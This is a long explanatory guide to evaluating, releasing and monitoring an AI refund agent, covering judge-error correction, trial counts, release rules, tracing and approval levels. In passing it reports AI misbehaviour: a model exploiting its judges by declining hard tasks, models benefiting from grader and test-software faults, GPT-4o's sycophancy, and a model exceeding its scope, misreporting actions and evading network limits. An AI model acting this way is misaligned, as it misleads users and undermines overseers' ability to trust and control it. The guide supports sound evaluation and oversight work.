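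Suppose the sensitivity is 0.98 and the specificity is 0.70, and the judge passes 900 of 1,000 test conversations. The agent seems to have met the threshold exactly. But if only 882 of the conversations were good, the judge would pass about 865 of them, plus about 35 of the 118 poor ones, which also makes 900. The shop can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

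The agent's estimated score is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.68, or 88.2%, which is below the threshold.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 method for correcting results from imperfect screening tests. It shows that the raw score can be too high or too low. With the shop's judge, the raw score is too high for agents whose true rate is below about 94% and too low for agents above that.

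Companies more often report how well a judge agrees with people. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, which follows a 2025 conference talk, describes how the company does this for Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. At least three product experts label real conversations, and Shopify treats their agreement with each other as the most a judge can achieve. Rewriting the judges' prompts raised their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.02, barely better than chance, to 0.61. The people agreed with each other at 0.69. Shopify then replaces the judge with a person in randomly chosen conversations, and trusts the judge once it is hard to tell which verdicts came from a person.

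These are Shopify's own figures, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked them. It gives no sample size and doesn't say which way the judges err. That omission matters, because a judge can agree well with people and still mislead. The refund shop's judge would agree with staff on about 95% of conversations, with a kappa of about 0.73, and still give 90% to an agent whose true rate is 88%. (Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable.)

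Shopify also used its judges to train a model, and the model learned to exploit them, for example by explaining why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. After Shopify updated the judges to recognise such behaviour, their average correlation with human verdicts rose from 0.66 to 0.75. A team that repeatedly edits its agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores could run into the same problem more slowly.

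The error rates are themselves estimates. If the staff had labelled 100 good and 100 poor conversations, the method of Lee and colleagues would put the true rate between about 84% and 95%, with 95% confidence. The agent may therefore still meet the threshold, but the raw 90% is no longer evidence that it does. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most conversations are good. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the staff would instead divide the same 200 labels into roughly 140 good conversations and 60 poor ones.

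Staff could also grade 200 random conversations without using the judge. If they found 176 good, the range would be about 83% to 92%, slightly narrower than with the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to do so on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. For a single release decision, the shop might as well have people grade manner. The judge becomes more useful once the agent is live, with thousands of conversations to score.

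#### Comparing two versions of the agent

If the shop reuses the same labels for its next version, it could wrongly conclude that the better version is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which a model judge graded two models' answers to biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

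The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the correction magnified the difference. The correction formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.68 for the shop's judge, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate. Fiedler's judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so the same error becomes more than ten points.

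The safest course is to label some transcripts from each version. A rewrite that makes the agent more apologetic, for instance, could easily change which poor conversations the judge misses. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates and J, with their uncertainty, beside any corrected score. If the judge is poor, the team should make a weaker claim rather than pick whichever estimate looks best.

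Fiedler got better results from another method, PPI++. It starts with the pass rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on the labelled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points.

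Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because methods like PPI++ can give wrong results when the share of good answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test. These positions are compatible. If the shop labels a random sample from the version it is testing, PPI++ is probably the better choice. If it deliberately collects extra failures to label, the older formula is safer, as long as the judge catches those failures as often as ordinary ones. Failures taken from customer complaints may be unusually obvious, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

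### How many trials a release needs

Anthropic describes two ways to summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, pass@5 is practically 100%, while pass^5 is 0.95^5, or 77%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for five fixes and keep one that works. The shop can't choose among refunds after the agent has paid them, so it should use pass^k. At that success rate, a customer who contacts the shop five times has a 23% chance of meeting at least one mistake.

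The 77% figure holds only if every task is equally difficult. If the agent always succeeded on 95 of 100 tasks and always failed on the other five, its average and its pass^5 would both be 95%. The shop can tell these cases apart by running each task five times. Scattered failures suggest the agent is unreliable, while repeated failures on the same task suggest a gap in the policy or the instructions. Anthropic warns that a task a leading model never passes in many trials is usually broken.

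A pass rate should also be reported with a range. If the agent passes 190 of 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. Across 2,000 conversations a day, that range means about 55 to 180 mistakes.

The shop's threshold for correct decisions is "at least 95%". The product owner has to decide whether this means that the agent scores at least 95% in the test, or that the test shows with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%. Under the stricter reading, the agent needs 196 passes in 200 trials, and an agent whose true rate is 97% would achieve that only 28% of the time. With 500 trials, it needs 484 passes, and the same agent would pass the test about two-thirds of the time. With a small test, the product owner therefore has to choose between a strict rule that delays many agents that are good enough and a lenient rule that lets through some that are not.

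Testing for rare failures takes more trials. The shop allows wrong refunds in at most 0.5% of conversations. An agent exactly at that limit would complete 600 trials without a wrong refund about 5% of the time (0.995^600), so 600 trials without one support the claim that the agent meets the limit with 95% confidence. If the shop wants to allow one wrong refund in the test, it needs about 950 trials. It has to choose a plan before testing, because adding trials after a failure until the agent passes makes a false pass more likely. Even an agent that pays a wrong refund in only 0.1% of conversations would fail the 600-trial test 45% of the time.

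The trials must also be independent. Running 50 requests 12 times each shows how much the agent varies on those 50, but little about how it will handle a new one. The shop should draw 600 old tickets at random from those the engineers didn't use while writing the agent's instructions.

The test then needs a person or a model to play the customers. Shopify built a simulator in which a language model plays merchants, pursuing goals taken from real conversations, and talks to each candidate version of Sidekick. Shopify says the simulator catches problems before release, but gives no figures on how closely it matches real merchants. If the shop's simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, the agent will look better in testing than it is.

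The returns manager also has to decide the right answer for 600 tickets, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each. Trusting the original staff decisions and reviewing only the tickets where the agent disagreed would take less time, but those reviews could only raise the agent's score and would miss cases where the staff and the agent made the same mistake.

### Scores that mislead

Running more trials doesn't correct a faulty test. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact results impossible to reproduce. Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after these faults were fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise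 came from the set-up, so we can't tell how much the faults had lowered the score.

Faulty graders can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

A fault in the test software can also produce an apparent improvement. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a newer model on data-analysis tasks, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before passing the result on to Anthropic's research team, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. These clauses happened to avoid a defect in the test software, and much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the defect.

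This account comes from Arize, which sells tools for reading transcripts and based its article on a talk Buleandra gave at Arize's own conference. Arize doesn't name the models, describe the defect or say how much of the gain remained. The refund shop could easily make a similar mistake. If its test database timed out on long order histories, and a new version of the agent happened to request only the last five orders, that version would score higher without being any better at refunds.

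Leftover data can also inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by looking at the history of code changes from earlier trials. If one trial left a $64 refund in the shop's database, the next could pass even if the agent did nothing, so the software must reset the database between trials.

Anthropic doesn't trust a score until somebody has examined the test and read some transcripts. When the shop compares two versions of the agent, the most useful transcripts come from tasks that one version passed and the other failed. It should also read some from tasks that both passed, because an overly lenient grader could otherwise go unnoticed.

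Husain and Shankar argue that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more informative. This seems right for tests that help engineers find weaknesses. But a shop that expects to release an agent at 95% needs to test it on requests that resemble its normal traffic, so it should keep the difficult tasks in a separate set. A third set holds regression tests, which the agent should almost always pass.

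### The shop's release rule

The product owner writes the release rule before anyone runs the final test, and the head of support signs it. In this example, 540 of the 600 old tickets are ordinary requests and 60 should go to a person. The agent finishes 500 of the ordinary requests and passes the other 40 to a person.

| Criterion | What the test must show |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | None in 600 requests |
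| Correct decisions | At least 484 of the 500 ordinary requests that the agent finishes |
| Promised refunds | None missing among 600 promises, which requires extra trials |
| Payments without an identity check or above the limit | The refund tool rejects every attempt |
| Cases for a person | The agent passes on all of 150 such cases, including 90 extra ones |
| Needless transfers | At most 54 of the 540 ordinary requests |
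| Manner | Staff approve at least 180 of 200 random conversations |
| Regression tests | The agent passes all of them, or somebody explains each failure |

The shop requires 95% confidence for the mistakes that cost customers or the shop money, and for the cases that need a person. It accepts the plain score for the agent's manner and for needless transfers, because those mistakes do less damage. The agent must meet every requirement.

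The decision to release the agent depends on more than test scores. The returns manager and the head of support also read every failed transcript and 50 successful ones, and either can stop the release by writing down a concern. The product owner can answer the concern with evidence but can't overrule it. The two reviewers have this power because the tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of.

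If the agent fails, the engineers fix it and the shop tests it on a new sample, because the engineers have seen the old one. But repeated attempts weaken the standard. An agent exactly at the limit for wrong refunds has about a 5% chance of passing that part of the test in one attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five. The shop should record every attempt and ask for a larger sample after several failures.

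### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was being used as a chat model, but deciding whether to release an agent is the same kind of decision.

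According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24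 hours.

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because people often like being agreed with. The refund shop would have the same problem if it relied on customer ratings, because customers would rate an overgenerous agent too highly.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It said problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of the problems was testers' judgement. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

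This is OpenAI's own account, and it supports the shop's decision to let a reader stop a release. But it leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that was common, stopping a release whenever they felt uneasy would cause many needless delays. Asking people to write down a specific concern should help, because somebody can then test it. "It feels off" might become "it agrees with users who are plainly wrong", which a team could check in an afternoon.

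After testing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release it. The model was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

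Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, or misreported its actions. The article adds that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

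These articles all draw on one Wall Street Journal report, for which the newspaper interviewed Jain. The coverage gives no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set its standard in advance. Other pressures may also have influenced the decision. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent had got around its network restrictions during training, though Mint reports that this was a different model. At the end of September, OpenAI planned to investigate why the new model had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

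According to Jain, the model's greater persistence did not make up for its failure to stay within its limits. The refund shop could face a smaller version of the trade-off Jain described. If the engineers tell the agent to finish more requests without help, it may also start to settle cases that it should pass to a person. After such a change, the shop has to rerun all the release tests, including the 150 cases that should go to a person, even if the only aim was to reduce needless transfers.

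## Building monitoring into the product

Before the release tests, the returns manager decided the right answer to every ticket. Live conversations have no answers set in advance, and no employee at this shop watches them. Suppose the agent promised the customer with the cracked lamp a $64 refund within five working days, and three weeks later she writes again to say the money has not arrived. The shop then has to find out what happened in the earlier conversation.

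### What a run record has to contain

The refund call may have failed, the payment provider may have rejected the payment, or the agent may have refunded a different order. The messages alone can't separate these explanations, because the customer could have received the same confirmation in each case. A fuller record of the run might look like this:

```
Run 58213: refund agent version 41, started 10:14:02, took 38 seconds
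    Model requested: model A     Model that answered: model A, August build
    Instructions: version 17     Tools: version 9     Returns policy: version 6
    Customer's message: stored separately, reference M-58213
    Step 1: identity check
        Arguments: email address, order number
        Result: match, customer 7719
    Step 2: order look-up
        Arguments: customer 7719
        Result: order 30442, one lamp, $64, paid by card, delivered 9 days ago
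    Step 3: policy look-up
        Arguments: damaged goods
        Result: refund allowed for 30 days
    Step 4: refund
        Arguments: order 30442, $64, request key R-58213
        First attempt: timed out after 10 seconds
        Second attempt: accepted as refund 9915
    Step 5: confirmation email
        Result: sent
    Approval: none required
    Escalation: none
    Outcome (added later)
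        Same night: refund 9915 is in the refunds table
        Day 3: payment provider reports that the customer's bank rejected it
        Day 21: customer contacts the shop again
```

The agent made no mistake here. The payment failed three days after the conversation ended, probably because the customer's card had expired. If the shop had checked only the agent's last message, or even its own refunds table, it would have counted this run as a success.

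The version numbers matter because the shop keeps changing the agent. For example, the shop recently decided to count the 30 days for damaged goods up to the date the customer first reports the damage. An earlier refusal may have followed the policy at the time, but an investigator can't tell without knowing which version the agent read. The record also needs the tool results as the agent received them, because a later correction to an order would hide what the agent saw.

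The request key identifies one intended payment. If the payment provider pays each key only once, retrying after a timeout can't refund the customer twice. When a person approves an action, the record should contain their name, the time and the exact action they saw. When a case is escalated, the record should contain the reason for escalation and the person's decision. The shop also has to store the run number in the refunds table so that a rejected payment can be matched to the conversation that caused it.

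Even a complete record does not show why the model chose one order over another. An engineer who finds the faulty step still has to run several trials to see how often the fault occurs.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The shop can use an existing format for most of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets standards for the data software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the spans in an agent's run. In the lamp example, one `invoke_agent` span would contain five `execute_tool` spans and a span for each model call.

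The agent span has fields for the agent's version, the conversation ID, and the length of the model's input and output. It has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. If the agent starts behaving differently when the shop has changed nothing, these two fields are the first to compare.

OpenTelemetry calls the whole tree of spans a trace. By default, a trace contains much less than the transcript. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should leave out instructions, messages and model outputs unless the operator chooses to include them, because they are often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A shop that used a standard tracing library with its default settings could see that the refund tool ran for two seconds, but not which order it refunded or how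 much it paid.

For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span, so the operator can control access to each separately. The document still has a "TODO" where it should explain how to record those references.

The shop would also have to add some fields of its own. The agent conventions, in the version published before a reorganisation in June 2026, have no field for the prompt version. The simplest solution is to give the agent a new version number whenever anything changes and keep a list of what each version contained. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions also have no field for a human approval, and nothing that ties an approval to the action it authorised.

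These conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, where they can change on their own schedule. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, but OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move. Datadog, a monitoring company, mentions no stable release in its monthly summary, *OpenTelemetry News*, up to October.

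Field names can change after a team has built on them. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of data, lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A chart that searched for the old name would go blank after an upgrade. To limit this, OpenTelemetry tells maintainers of existing libraries to keep the older names until the operator opts in to the new ones.

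OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, so the shop can mistake a failure for good news. It can check by comparing its run records with the payment provider's refunds. If the provider made 900 refunds yesterday and the run records contain only 700 accepted refund calls, the recording has failed. Two overlapping libraries can also cause overcounting by recording one refund call twice.

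Many teams seem to record their agents' runs without a way to judge them. LangChain, which sells monitoring and testing tools, surveyed more than 1,300 people for *State of Agent Engineering* in late 2025. About 89% said they could observe their agents' runs in some way, but only about 52% ran evaluations on test sets. The respondents chose to take part and nobody independent has checked the figures, but the gap is consistent with the shortage of benchmark sets that Pan and colleagues found.

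### What each signal proves

Anthropic says production monitoring provides ground truth about how an agent performs but lacks ground truth for grading it. Both are true because live data shows what the agent did with real customers, but usually not what it should have done. Some signals are more useful than others for judging what it should have done.

#### Verified outcomes

The strongest evidence comes from systems the agent doesn't control. A nightly job can compare the refunds the agent promised, the rows in the refunds table and the payments the provider reports. If a promised refund has no row in the table, a customer is waiting for money that nobody has sent. The shop's accounts are wrong if a payment has no row.

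A match between the agent's records and the payment provider's report proves only that the money moved as the agent reported. Even a refund to an impostor would match. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because a refund made this afternoon may not appear in the provider's report until tomorrow. The shop should count a payment as missing only once it is overdue.

Repeat contact about the same order is another useful sign. A lamp customer who contacts the shop again within two weeks probably still has a problem, although she may only want to order a replacement. The measure misses customers who gave up, and those who phoned instead if the phone system keeps separate records. It will also rarely catch customers who received too much money, because they have little reason to get back in touch.

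#### Behaviour during the run

The run records show tool errors, repeated calls, loops and conversations that stop halfway. These signals take little effort to collect and are available immediately, so they are useful for finding broken tools. If refund calls usually time out once in 200 attempts and today time out once in 10, an engineer should check the payment provider before anyone reads a transcript.

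Counts of steps, tool calls and abandoned conversations are weak evidence of whether the agent made the right decision. An agent that looks up an order three times may be correcting its own mistake, while one that refunds the wrong item may finish in five steps. A fall in the number of tool calls might mean that the agent has become more efficient, or that it has stopped reading the returns policy. Customers may abandon a conversation because they have their answer or because they are frustrated.

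#### Customers' reactions

Ratings and complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But according to Anthropic, this feedback is sparse and self-selected, leans towards severe problems, and rarely explains what went wrong.

A customer's rating also reflects the outcome of the claim, not just how well the agent handled it. A customer may give one star because the agent correctly refused a late claim. Ratings are more useful when the shop compares similar cases, such as valid claims that the agent approved.

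#### Model-judge scores

The shop can use a model judge to score every conversation for about $40 a day. It can store each score with the run's record, since the OpenTelemetry conventions include an event for evaluation results. Wang notes that this event only carries the score, so the operator still has to produce it.

The judge's error rates may change as the conversations do. The average approval rate can also change when neither the judge nor the agent has. Suppose the judge approves the agent's manner in 96% of conversations that end in a refund and 80% of those that end in a refusal. If a quarter of conversations end in refusals, the average is 92%. After Christmas, when more customers return things late, refusals might rise to half of all conversations. The average would then fall to 88%, below the shop's threshold of 90%, even though the agent is as polite as before. The shop should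 track the approval rates for refunds and refusals separately.

### No human needed, or problem solved

Managers most often want to know the share of conversations that the agent finishes without human help, which the customer-service industry calls containment. If live traffic resembles the shop's release test, the agent finishes about 1,670 of its 2,000 daily conversations without help, so containment is about 83%.

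Containment doesn't measure whether the agent solved the problem, since it includes customers who give up after a wrong refusal. If the agent decides 95% of those 1,670 requests correctly, about 84 customers a day get a wrong decision, and the agent correctly finishes about 79% of all conversations.

When a vendor charges by results, the definition of a result affects the bill. In 2025 Intercom charged 99 cents for each resolution by its customer-service agent, Fin. It counted a resolution when the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory. It also counted an "assumed resolution" when the customer left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

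The assumption is reasonable for a customer who asked for the return address. It is much weaker for one who asked for a refund, because she may leave after the agent wrongly tells her she isn't entitled to it. Our shop would pay about $83 a day for wrong decisions if it bought its agent on these terms and all 84 customers left quietly.

Ada, a competing vendor, has argued that containment is misleading. It counts a conversation as resolved only if it is relevant, accurate and safe and involves no human agent. This definition is stricter, but Ada has a commercial interest in the comparison. Someone also still has to decide whether each conversation was accurate, and neither definition requires proof that a refund reached the customer.

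The shop can avoid the argument by reporting several figures side by side. It could publish the shares of conversations that the agent finished, promised refunds that arrived, customers who came back within two weeks, and randomly sampled decisions that the returns manager approved. If a change to the agent made it harder for customers to reach a person, the product owner would see the first figure rise and probably the third as well.

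### How many conversations to read

The signals above will miss some failures, so people have to read transcripts. How many they need to read depends on how rare the failure is.

A reviewer who reads a random 2% of conversations, or 40 a day, will find at least one wrong decision of any kind on about 82% of days if there are 84 a day. Wrong refunds are rarer. At the shop's limit of 0.5%, there are ten a day. The chance that her sample misses all ten is about 0.98^10, or 82%, so she will find at least one on only about 18% of days.

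She would have to read about 520 conversations a day to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of that day's wrong refunds. At six minutes each, that would take 52 hours. If wrong refunds suddenly doubled to 20 a day, her daily sample of 40 would still include none of them on two days out of three.

The shop can do better by using a flagger, which is software that picks out suspicious conversations to read. It might look for refunds that differ from the price on the order, customers with two similar orders, or accounts whose email address changed that morning. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations. It flags 8 of the 10 wrong refunds and about 60 of the other 1,990 conversations, leaving about 68 to review.

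| | Random sample | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations read each day | 40 | About 68 |
| Reviewing time | 4 hours | About 7 hours |
| Wrong refunds found each day | 0.2 on average | 8 |
| Cost at $30 an hour | $120 | About $204 |
| Cost per wrong refund found | $600 | About $25 |

Even with these figures, the shop still needs the random sample, because without it the shop would have no way of knowing that the flagger catches 80%. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations never see the other two wrong refunds, so they can't easily tell a flagger that catches 80% from one that catches everything.

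The flagger also checks only for problems that somebody expected. Suppose a delivery company changes its date format, and the agent starts to misread delivery dates and refuse valid claims in 2% of conversations. No tool reports an error and no amount looks odd, so the flagger misses all 40 affected customers each day. A reviewer who reads 40 random conversations a day has a 55% chance of finding at least one of these cases on the first day and a 91% chance within three days.

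The two methods also work well together when the shop wants to estimate the true rate. A month of random reading covers 1,200 conversations. If six contain a wrong refund, the daily number could be anywhere from about 4 to 22, with 95% confidence. The shop can narrow that range by counting the flagged conversations in full and using the random sample only for the rest:

total failures = failures among flagged + failures in the unflagged sample × (all unflagged ÷ unflagged sampled)

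Suppose reviewers find 240 wrong refunds among the month's flagged conversations. They also read 1,200 of the 57,960 unflagged ones and find one more. That one represents about 48 wrong refunds, so the estimate is 288 for the month, or 9.6 a day. The range is now about 8 to 17 a day, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that single unflagged failure.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a wrong refund. About 60 of the 68 flagged conversations are fine, and a reviewer who clears 60 harmless cases a day may begin to clear the other eight too. The shop could mix the flagged and random conversations so that reviewers don't know which is which, and add a few old cases whose answers it knows. Anthropic also warns about reviewer fatigue, and suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week.

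### Privacy, storage and reviewers' time

A tracing system often keeps only some of its records to save money. For an agent that pays out money, this is riskier than the reviewer's sampling, because nobody can investigate a run that the system discarded. If each of the shop's records takes up 50 kilobytes, all 2,000 need about 100 megabytes a day, or 37 gigabytes a year, which is small enough that the shop can afford to keep every run.

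Privacy is a better reason to keep less. Customers give their names and addresses, and some describe an injury from a broken product or send a photograph of their living room. An engineer investigating a timeout needs the tool's error message but not the photograph. Storing customers' messages separately lets the shop give her the technical record without the conversation.

The shop can also keep the two parts for different lengths of time. It might delete messages after 90 days and keep the versions, tool calls and outcomes for as long as a customer can dispute a payment. Tool arguments contain personal data too, so the shop would have to replace the email address in the identity check with a customer number. If a customer complains on day 85, somebody must be able to stop the deletion for that case.

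Deleting conversations early also has a drawback, because when the returns manager tightens a definition, she can regrade only the old conversations the shop still has. Keeping a small set of transcripts with the personal details removed would let her do this, but removing them reliably takes work because customers mention them in free text.

Reviewers' time is the largest expense in this example. Reading the random and flagged conversations takes about 11 hours a day and costs $324, compared with $40 for the model judge. The shop could spend less by making the flagger stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of conversations and caught 60% of wrong refunds, reviewers would have about 26 flagged cases to read each day, but they would miss four wrong refunds instead of two. That may be a good trade if the shop can rarely recover the money, because the main benefit of finding a wrong refund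 is then to learn its cause, and reviewers may learn almost as much from six a day as from eight.

### Changing traffic and late results

The shop built its release test from old tickets. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about collection fees and missing screws, which the test doesn't cover. The agent may still score 97% on the test while handling furniture requests badly. Anthropic lists this kind of false confidence among the weaknesses of automated tests and expects live monitoring to catch the change in traffic.

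To check whether the test resembles live traffic, the returns manager can sort each week's conversations by product, reason for return and days since delivery, then compare the proportions with those in the test. If furniture makes up 15% of live requests and none of the test, she should add furniture requests from the random sample. A test made only from flagged conversations would be much harder than normal traffic, so its score would no longer predict how many customers the agent will fail.

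Some outcomes take weeks to appear. A customer may dispute a card payment long after the conversation, and an impostor's victim may not notice the refund until she checks her account. The shop should count failures by the date of the conversation rather than the date of the report. If half of all wrong refunds in the past were discovered within 14 days, and the shop knows of three from conversations two weeks ago, the eventual total is probably about six. A chart that plotted three beside the complete figures for earlier months would show a false improvement.

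For some agents, nearly all the evidence of how well they work comes late. Pan and colleagues list delayed feedback as a difficulty in evaluation, and one team they interviewed uses an agent to help clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. If such an agent prepared 100 requests a day and the insurer took three weeks to reply, the agent could make the same mistake in 2,100 requests before the first rejection arrived.

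A team waiting for an insurer's decisions has to rely on earlier, weaker evidence. A clinician can check a sample of requests on the day the agent prepares them, and code can check that every required document is attached. When the decisions arrive, the team can see whether the early checks predicted them. If the insurer rejects requests that passed every check as often as those that failed some, the checks measure the wrong things.

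### Monitoring as a legal duty

Monitoring is becoming a legal requirement for some systems. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company that only uses a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks.

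The refund agent is probably outside this category, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components in regulated products. If the same company later used an agent to sort job applications, that agent might well be inside it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

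The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version recommends that organisations have a monitoring plan for deployed systems, with ways to collect users' reports, override the system's decisions, respond to incidents and take the system out of service.

The AI Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, where those logs are under their control. A company that applied the shop's 90-day limit to its whole run record would delete these logs too early.

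## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

Monitoring usually detects a wrong refund only after the shop has paid it. Late detection is acceptable for a badly worded email, but the shop may never recover $900 refunded to an impostor. The product owner therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take by itself and which need a person's permission.

### Rating every action

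The engineer and the returns manager start by listing everything the agent's tools permit, which is usually more than the shop wants the agent to do. The email tool is meant for confirmations, but if it accepts any text and any address, the agent could send one customer's order history to another. The refund tool may also allow refunds to a card other than the original. They also have to list refusals, because turning down a valid claim is one of the agent's most harmful mistakes, and it can do that just by replying, without a tool call.

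They then rate each action by how much a mistake could cost, whether the shop can undo it, and who bears the loss. The last rating matters because the shop notices its own losses sooner than those of customers who give up after being wrongly refused.

The product owner gives each action one of four levels: act alone, act and report, ask first, or never. "Act and report" means the agent goes ahead and a person can check the action soon afterwards.

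| Action | Damage from a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | None | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Look up an order after the identity check | Very little | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Look up an order before the identity check | A customer loses privacy | No | Never |
| Pass the case to support | A few minutes of staff time | Yes | Act alone |
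| Send the standard confirmation to the address on the account | The customer expects the wrong amount or date | Yes, with a second email | Act alone |
| Email other text, or use another address | A customer loses privacy, or the shop makes a promise it has to keep | No | Never |
| Refund up to $250 in total on one order, to the original card | The shop loses up to $250 | Rarely, once the money has left | Act and report |
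| Refund more than $250 on one order | The shop loses up to the price of the order | Rarely, once the money has left | Ask first |
| Refund to a different card | The shop pays an impostor and still owes the buyer | Rarely | Ask first |
| Refuse a claim | The customer loses the price of the item | Yes, if somebody notices | Act and report |
| Change the policy, its instructions or its own limit | Every later customer may get a wrong decision | Only in part | Never |

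The shop can sometimes make an action safer instead of having the agent ask first. If it holds each refund until the end of the day, a reviewer can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves. Customers will hardly notice the delay because they already expect to wait five working days. The email tool can fill in a fixed template and take the address from the account, so the agent cannot send anything else. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends building such limits into the software rather than relying on instructions to the model.

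The framework describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted the work of its internal IT agent in much the same way. Dayos rated each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

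Dayos reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. It also counts access requests as fully reversible, which seems optimistic, because someone given access by mistake will still know what they read after the company withdraws it.

### When a review is worth its cost

An approval prompt asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on the chance that the action is wrong (p), the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches (d), the loss from a wrong action (L), and the cost of the review (c).

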